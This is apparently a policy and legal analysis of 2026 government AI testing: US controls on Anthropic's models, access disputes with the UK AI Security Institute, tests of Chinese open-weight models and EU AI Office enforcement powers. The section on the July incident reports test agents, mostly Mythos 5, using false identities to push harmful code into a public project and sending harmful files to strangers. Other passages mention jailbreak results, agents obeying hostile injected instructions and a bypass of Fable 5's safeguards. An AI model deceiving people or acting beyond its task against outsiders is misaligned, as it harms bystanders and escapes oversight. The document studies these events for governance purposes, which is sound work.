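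The four signatory members could also set up the repository as a separate project, open to any other institute that wanted to join. They would need nobody's permission, but they could not present the results as the Network's. They would also have to work without Singapore, which has led or co-led all three joint tests, unless it chose to join.

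## How the United States controlled access to American models in 2026

Like the Network, the UK AI Security Institute gets access to unreleased models only if their developers agree. By October 2025 it had tested more than thirty models, some before release and some after. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister called this testing voluntary collaboration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain would need legislation to give the institute a right of access.

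Such an arrangement formally involves only the institute and the developer, but the US government intervened twice in 2026. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a developer based in San Francisco, to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them.

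### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer networks. The British institute had access to both before release, according to a minister in the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence* (Hansard, 2026). The US government had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted by Reuters in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

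Three days after the release, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick containing the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

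Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic complained that he gave no details. It later traced the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tried could produce the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but more than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. The government has not published its own analysis for outsiders to compare with Anthropic's.

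Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who did such evaluations, he pointed to CAISI, the American member of the Network.

### Whether using a model is an export

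Export law lets the US government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad, and the transfer of technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analysed on Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. BIS can send this notice, known as an "is-informed" letter, privately and without first publishing a rule.

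Commerce had never before treated access to a model as an export. A customer who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and receives text back, and the model's weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to the Mondaq analysis, companies relied widely on those opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers took the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

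It was also unclear what Commerce was controlling. The 2018 Act covers "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce, applied to model weights but not to models themselves.

The scope of the order is even harder to reconcile with the regulations. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, yet Lutnick required a licence for Canadians and Britons too. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but they found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. The argument that a Chinese agent can open an account from Canada could be used to defend the order, but it would also justify a worldwide licence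 for almost anything sold online.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned the procedure on 18 June. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency process and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had judged other models by the same standard and had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. Kessler answered in July that an is-informed letter does not need the interagency process that a licence does. This may be right for section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how Commerce could use the power over emerging technologies without following the procedure it requires.

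Like an international organization, the Commerce Department has only the powers given to it, in its case by Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded those powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so the courts may never decide whether using a model counts as an export, as BIS claimed. If they do not, BIS can make the same claim about the next model.

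### How the June controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported that the exemption covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Anthropic described the organisations that regained Mythos 5 as American. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for the two models.

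Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, eighteen days after the order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". The statement shows a complete withdrawal, although S&P Global later described the outcome as a partial reversal. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Mayer Brown's later analysis puts the second letter a week after the first, though the dates it gives are two weeks apart.

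To reach that point, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised to give US officials more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing. It made no comparable offer to foreign testers in the same announcement, although it hoped to widen access to Mythos 5 among international partners if the US government agreed.

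The British institute had no power to change this. As written, the licence requirement applied to the institute, which had tested both models only weeks before. Its findings on the safeguards did not affect whether it could continue, and Anthropic's willingness to share the models no longer mattered, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for unlicensed access.

### Requests in place of orders

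While the June controls were still in force, the administration began to use a lighter method. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI did so and called the limit a short-term step. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

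President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set out a voluntary process. Developers could give the government a model up to thirty days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. The order also ruled out turning this process into a licensing regime. But according to the press article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said in late June that no such process existed yet. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at [its] disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

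The public still knew little about the rules over the summer. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported in August that the review would cover only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators asked for the standards behind access limits. In September, organisations on the left and right asked the administration to release its security framework, which it had declined to make public, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

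### The September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to a set of US organisations, but not to the British institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. At about the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, described both cases in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who leads the Commons committee on business and trade. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute was in daily contact with the industry, including Anthropic, and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers.

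The institute tested one company's strongest model but could not test the other's, although it had the same legal powers in both cases. Its mandate and technical skill therefore cannot explain the difference.

Politico reported a possible explanation on 24 September. It said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and described the practice as existing policy for every new frontier model.

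That last claim is difficult to check because no published source gives the order of testing. The British institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June, and GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. These tests fit the stated policy if American testers had finished with each model first. Bloomberg's report in Business Standard instead called the request a change of US policy.

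It is also uncertain whether the request kept Mythos 5.1 from the British. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents it as the cause, but De Zoete's letter gave no reason, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had offered the institute no explanation. Nobody has published the date of the request. The best evidence for a link is Anthropic's release announcement, which said the company was coordinating with the US government to extend access to international partners. Three weeks before Politico's report, then, Washington already had some influence over who received the model.

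### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give the institute early access. Rozen reported that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech in London that his government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

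Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, so the Gemini test alone does not show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed sharing. Narayan did not list the other models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at seventeen days, the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It may have been longer, and the institute had already gone without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks when Politico published its story.

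Access to OpenAI's models continued into the winter. In early December the institute published results from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra it had received before release. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the model completed the institute's most advanced hacking test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. The testers had planned to use that test for several months.

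When Bloomberg pressed Narayan in October on how long the American agreement would last, he was confident about the latest models but cautious about the longer term. NDTV Profit quoted him as saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### What a foreign evaluator depends on

Anthropic had to obey the June order, but as far as is publicly known it could lawfully have refused in September, since none of the reports mentions a legal basis or a penalty. An evaluator in London might therefore have persuaded a developer in September, whereas in June it would have needed the Commerce Department to grant a licence.

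In practice the difference was smaller, because developers had good reason to treat a request almost as an instruction. Anthropic had lost its two newest products for more than two weeks in June, and Kessler had since told Congress that his bureau could act against companies that stayed outside the voluntary process.

The September request was also harder to challenge. Lutnick had named the provisions he relied on, so lawyers could test his reading of them, members of Congress could ask about procedure and a customer could sue. The White House published neither the request nor its reversal. A company that complies with an informal request usually has no government decision to challenge in court, and a foreign institute is in an even weaker position because its arrangement is with the company. The US government was dealing with American companies on American territory, where its enforcement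 authority is strongest, and the published accounts do not suggest that it had promised Britain access.

Britain could reduce its dependence on the developers by making tests compulsory. In August Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a statutory duty, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Such a law could make a test by the institute a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not override an American export order. If the United States prohibited a developer from sharing a model that Britain required it to share, the developer would have to stay out of the British market or break one country's law.

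In a paper summarised by the University of Surrey, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments, which are the right parties to negotiate with. A binding agreement would give Britain a legal claim if the United States cut off its testers, but American negotiators would probably insist on a national security exception that would cover both of the 2026 interventions. An international testing body without American membership would face the same difficulty with every closed American model, though not with open-weight models.

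### Who should test first

The American case for reviewing models before the British do starts with security. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is useful to an attacker, and each additional institution that holds it is another place from which it could leak. US officials want to repair American systems before that can happen. The United States can also compel an American developer to fix a fault or delay a release more easily than any other country can, so it makes some sense to tell its officials first. The British lose little by waiting if the American review is short.

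British officials argue that the risks "do not stop at national borders", as a government statement put it in September. A criminal with access to a new model can attack a British hospital as easily as an American one. Later access also leaves Britain less time to find and fix its own vulnerabilities. Narayan said that two government pilots using frontier AI had helped to identify and address more than a thousand of them, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

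More testers also find more faults. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the British institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and Amazon's researchers still found a way past them that alarmed the US administration. Anthropic considers the flaw minor. If the administration was right that it was serious, the case for having a second government test models is stronger, because the American review before release did not prevent it.

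The American argument can justify a head start, but it weakens as the wait grows. Under the June executive order, developers could give the government a model up to thirty days before release. If American officials used all thirty days before sharing it, the British institute would receive the model on the day of its public release, too late to help fix problems beforehand. The official who explained the policy to Politico gave no time limit. The two governments could meet most of each other's concerns by agreeing on a limit. For example, British testers could start after ten days unless the US government gave specific reasons for a longer delay.

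## Testing without the consent of those affected

A foreign evaluator that loses access to closed American models can still test open-weight ones, including those from a country its government considers a rival. CAISI, the American institute, has published tests of Chinese open-weight models since 2025.

Tests can also affect people by accident. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing approached strangers on the live internet. Neither the Chinese developers nor the strangers had to agree beforehand, but their legal positions are very different, because the tester runs a downloaded model on its own machines and does not own a stranger's computer.

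### What the tests of Chinese models found

CAISI's first report, released in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also twelve times as likely as the American ones to obey hostile instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

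In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model scored 40 per cent on a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5, but slightly beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests. CAISI also found that it agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 per cent of the time in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated how far it lagged behind American models. The method comes from school examinations. Each model gets one ability score, θ, and each task one difficulty score, δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)})$. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these scores to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. On its published scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800,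 which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times as high. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

A single ability score hides differences between fields, so the estimated lag depends on the choice of tasks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months older. CAISI said it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of the nine it ran on V4 Pro were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train on the questions. These are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate to DeepSeek's, although outsiders cannot check the private tests.

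UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, looked only at hacking. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Each also had ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.2 the same month.

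| Chinese model | Tester | What it measured | Comparable American model | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

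On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an American model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when new. AISI's tests in 2025 had found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind, so the gap had narrowed. The institute was less confident about the network result because it came from fewer tests, and the simulated companies had no defenders.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model's hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6. Two governments reached much the same result with partly different tests, and neither needed access to Z.ai's laboratory.

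### Why a published model can be tested without foreign consent

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai's service. No American official entered China or compelled anyone there to act, so the ban on enforcing one's laws abroad did not apply. The test also imposed no duty on China, so it did not require China's consent under the third-state rule. China could forbid its developers to publish weights in future, but it cannot recall copies already held abroad.

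This freedom starts only when the weights are released. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, without saying how they had gained access. They ran only some of their tests, which they attributed to how the model was hosted.

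Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The model's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so UK AISI and CAISI gave it a wide margin of error. The two institutes did this work together, outside the Network's series of joint tests.

### What still limits the tester

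A tester needs authority under its own country's law or policy. NIST traces CAISI's work on Chinese models to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to study these models and publish evaluations of them. The British institute can test a Chinese model if ministers want it to. The Network's mission statement sets no limit by country, so its members could jointly test GLM-5.2 without amending anything, even though China is not a member.

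A model's licence can also limit testing. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A developer could forbid government use or, as some database companies have done with benchmarks, the publication of test results. A tester that broke such a term might owe the developer damages under private law, but it would not have wronged China under international law. In the United States, a copyright owner can normally obtain compensation from the federal government but not a court order to stop the use.

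Fair comparison is harder to guarantee. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models when it measured abilities, but left them on when it measured safeguards, even though it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards without any filters. People who download GLM-5.2's weights get the model in that form, but Z.ai's own service might add filters, and CAISI warned that results there could differ. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tests that asked it to write attack code, but this finding applies to the downloaded model and not necessarily to Z.ai's service.

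CAISI took care not to understate GLM-5.2's abilities. It used the settings Z.ai recommended, reproduced two of the company's published results to check for errors, and adopted a prompt from Z.ai after finding that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance and said its results were probably slight underestimates.

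CAISI printed Z.ai's claims beside its own findings, including the company's statement that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI had found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark. But printing a company's marketing claims does not give it a chance to answer the evidence, and the assessment does not mention inviting Z.ai to comment before publication. Such an invitation could have practical value, because a developer with a week to read a draft might ask about unexplained differences in scores. CAISI's assessment gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 per cent on a benchmark for writing attack code, while the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later gave the same model 24 per cent without stating a reason.

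The most pointed criticism of the DeepSeek report is about its framing. Hartford, who builds open models himself, objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. A model can indeed be easy to trick without its maker having planted anything. But the security results still matter, because an agent that sends a user's passwords to a criminal does the same damage whether or not DeepSeek intended it. The criticism applies more strongly to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who presented the report as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and a lesson in the danger of relying on foreign AI. CAISI's measurements may be sound, but a Chinese developer has reason to doubt a tester when the secretary who oversees it uses the results to promote the developer's competitors.

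### From a finding to a ban

CAISI's reports forbid nobody to use a Chinese model. A restriction takes a separate decision by someone with legal authority.

Governments can also restrict a model without any published test. In March 2025, six months before CAISI's first report, Commerce Department bureaus reportedly told staff that DeepSeek was banned on government devices (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). CGTN's *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek* (2025) attributes the story to Reuters, which cited unnamed sources. Neither account gives the legal basis for the ban.

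Australia's ban is better documented. On 4 February 2025 the head of its Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's security rules for its own departments and agencies. The direction required them to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices and block further use. Because it bound only Australian officials, Australia needed no jurisdiction over DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and private citizens could keep using the app.

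Italy went further a few days earlier and restricted the company itself. Its data protection authority used its power under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union, to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority acted because it found DeepSeek's answers about personal data inadequate, and the order did not depend on how the model performed in tests. The order did not apply to anyone in Italy who ran the published weights on a private computer, because doing so sent DeepSeek no data.

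China has objected mainly to restrictions like these. In February 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would never encourage companies to collect data illegally, and criticised other governments for stretching the concept of national security (CGTN, 2025). His colleague Mao Ning repeated that criticism in March after the reports from Washington.

In July 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs, and raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the threats lacked factual and legal grounds and amounted to "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary,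 notes that the ministry denied the accusation while calling distillation common in both countries. These statements concern bans, sanctions and alleged theft, and do not dispute any benchmark score.

The Chinese objection is much stronger against a restriction than against a test. A government that bans a product on security grounds should be able to explain the danger and give the company a chance to respond. A joint testing body could help by applying the same method to models from every country and inviting developers to comment on drafts.

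### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to test hacking ability. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*. Testers had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

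In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to win over the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to strangers and left material online that later agents found and reused. AISI found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had limited effects and that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

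The agents used a connection that their testers had deliberately left open. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported that they had not broken out of the institute's isolated machines. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They later notified GitHub, the American platform that hosted the software project, and contacted others whom the agents had approached. They also planned an outside review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

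AISI identified several mistakes of its own. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone and had no system monitoring the runs in real time. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and the technical paper, as Willison quotes it, also leaves this uncertain.

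### Whether the testers broke national law

Britain's main hacking statute is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to access a program or data and to know that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers people who are merely reckless about damaging a computer's operation, but they must still know that their act is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot commit either offence. The officials who started the agent meant it to attack a network the institute had built for the purpose, so on the published facts a conviction looks unlikely.

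That defence weakens with repetition, because an official who gave a similar agent open internet access today would know what happened in July. A court would still have to decide whether knowing that an agent might attack a stranger is the same as knowing that it will, and no reported British case has settled this for autonomous agents. Prosecutors generally cannot charge the Crown (the government itself) unless a statute allows it, but Crown employees have no such general protection.

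A person who lost time or money could sue the British government for negligence, since the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 makes it liable for many wrongs its employees commit. But English courts seldom compensate purely financial losses in negligence, and a volunteer who spent an evening examining suspicious code would have little to claim.

Suing a foreign state is harder because states are usually immune from each other's courts. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a US resident's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had taken place outside the United States. An American deceived by a London-based agent would probably face the same obstacle.

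### Whether Britain answers to other states

A separate body of law governs when one state is responsible to another. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001, in articles that courts often treat as a statement of customary law. A state is responsible for conduct that breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the conduct legally counts as the state's own.

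Attribution is fairly straightforward because the institute is part of a government department, and under Article 4 the acts of a state's organs are acts of the state. Under Article 7, this remains true when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. But Article 7 refers to organs, persons and entities, and nobody wrote it with software in mind. The simplest solution is to treat the agent as a tool and examine what the officials did, which was to start it with an open connection and no live monitoring. One could instead treat the agent like an official who exceeded his orders, which would make Britain answerable for each of the 19 actions as if an employee had taken them. No international court has chosen between these approaches.

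Schwab and colleagues note that two frontier developers also published accounts in July of agents acting against real systems during tests. When the tester is a private company, by contrast, its home state would generally be responsible only if the state had directed or controlled the test, or had failed in some duty of its own to prevent the harm. The fact that the company is based there is not enough to make the state responsible.

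It is harder to say which obligation Britain could have broken. Some governments, including France's, hold that a state violates another's sovereignty when it penetrates computers there without permission. Britain has said since 2018 that it sees no such specific rule for cyber operations, beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. Deceiving a volunteer programmer hardly amounts to coercing a state, so Britain probably did not break the law as it interprets it. It might have done so under the French view, but the published account describes mostly failed attempts, and an attempt that never gets into a computer is a weak basis for a claim.

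States must also take care that activities on their territory do not seriously injure others. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farms across the border in the United States. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. This is a duty of reasonable care, known as due diligence, and a state can meet it even if harm occurs.

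Governments disagree about whether this duty covers harm through computer networks. The Netherlands says it does, while the United States has found too little state practice to support a binding rule. If the duty applies, the institute's admission that it had not updated its view of the risk would help a complaining state show a lack of care. That state would still have to show serious harm, and none is known. Under the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens.

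Britain therefore probably owes no other state reparation for the July incident. It might owe reparation if a later test spread working malicious code through widely used software, because the harm could be serious and Britain would already have known of the risk from the July incident. The institute has promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and another government could reasonably treat those promises as the minimum that due diligence requires.

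If members of the Network ran such a test together, each state would be responsible for its own institute's part, because the Network has no legal personality. A treaty agency could be responsible in its own name but would probably have immunity in national courts, which might leave an injured bystander with nowhere to sue. In 2016, for example, an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity when Haitians sought compensation for a cholera epidemic linked to its peacekeepers. The founders of a testing agency could avoid the same result by setting up a claims procedure and a compensation fund before the agency runs its first test with internet access.

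## The EU AI Office and developers outside the Union

The European Union's AI Office is the only member of the Network that can order a developer to open a model for testing and fine the developer for refusing. Those powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 EU law on AI systems and the general-purpose models they are built on. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so the Office will achieve little unless it can use these powers on companies based outside the Union.

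### How the member states created the power

Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely within the single market. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, based the AI Act mainly on that article. They relied on it again for their 2026 amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

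The Council can normally pass a law such as the AI Act with the votes of 15 of the 27 governments, if they represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A government that loses the vote must still comply. Unlike most treaties, the Act binds companies directly, without a national law to put it into effect.

A law based on Article 114 has to remove real obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on most tobacco advertising because the treaty gave the EU no general power to regulate the market. The AI Act probably meets the requirement, since twenty-seven different sets of rules would make it harder to sell one model across the Union.

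### Which developers and models the Act covers

Article 2 applies the AI Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Under the Act's preamble, offering a model through an online interface counts as placing it on the market. An American developer with paying customers in Spain therefore falls under the Act even if the model stays on a server in Oregon. Because the duty depends on supply within the Union, the Commission does not have to rely on the contested effects doctrine.

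Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models carry "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception.

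The Act's drafters expected these categories to become outdated, so they let the Commission change the threshold and place a smaller model in the stricter tier if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission cannot add a model that only designs proteins, however dangerous, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality". Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law, but they have shown they can do so fairly quickly. In July 2026, less than eight months after the Commission proposed a set of amendments, they adopted a law that also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. Such systems had become widespread since 2024.

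A developer from outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative keeps the documentation for ten years, answers the Office's questions and must resign if the developer appears to be breaking the law. The Office therefore has a contact in the Union, but the representative does not have the model and cannot give the Office access to test it. Developers of open-weight models under a free licence need no representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

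### From an alert to a fine

A case can begin with the Act's scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Article 90 lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or belongs in the stricter tier. The Commission does not have to use its powers after an alert, and it can also use them without one.

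The European Commission usually requests documents next. *Article 91* allows it to ask for the technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline.

*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Office to evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member-state representatives, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers did.

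*Article 93*, also in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission require a developer to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These measures are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined. A developer may instead offer its own remedies, which the Commission can then make binding.

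The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps the fine at 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap when turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer can be fined if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's substantive rules, withholds or falsifies information, refuses to comply with a measure or refuses access.

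Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can see the documents the findings rely on, with trade secrets removed, and outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file under confidentiality terms. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The US Commerce Department gave Anthropic nothing comparable in June 2026, when its order to the company took effect as soon as it arrived.

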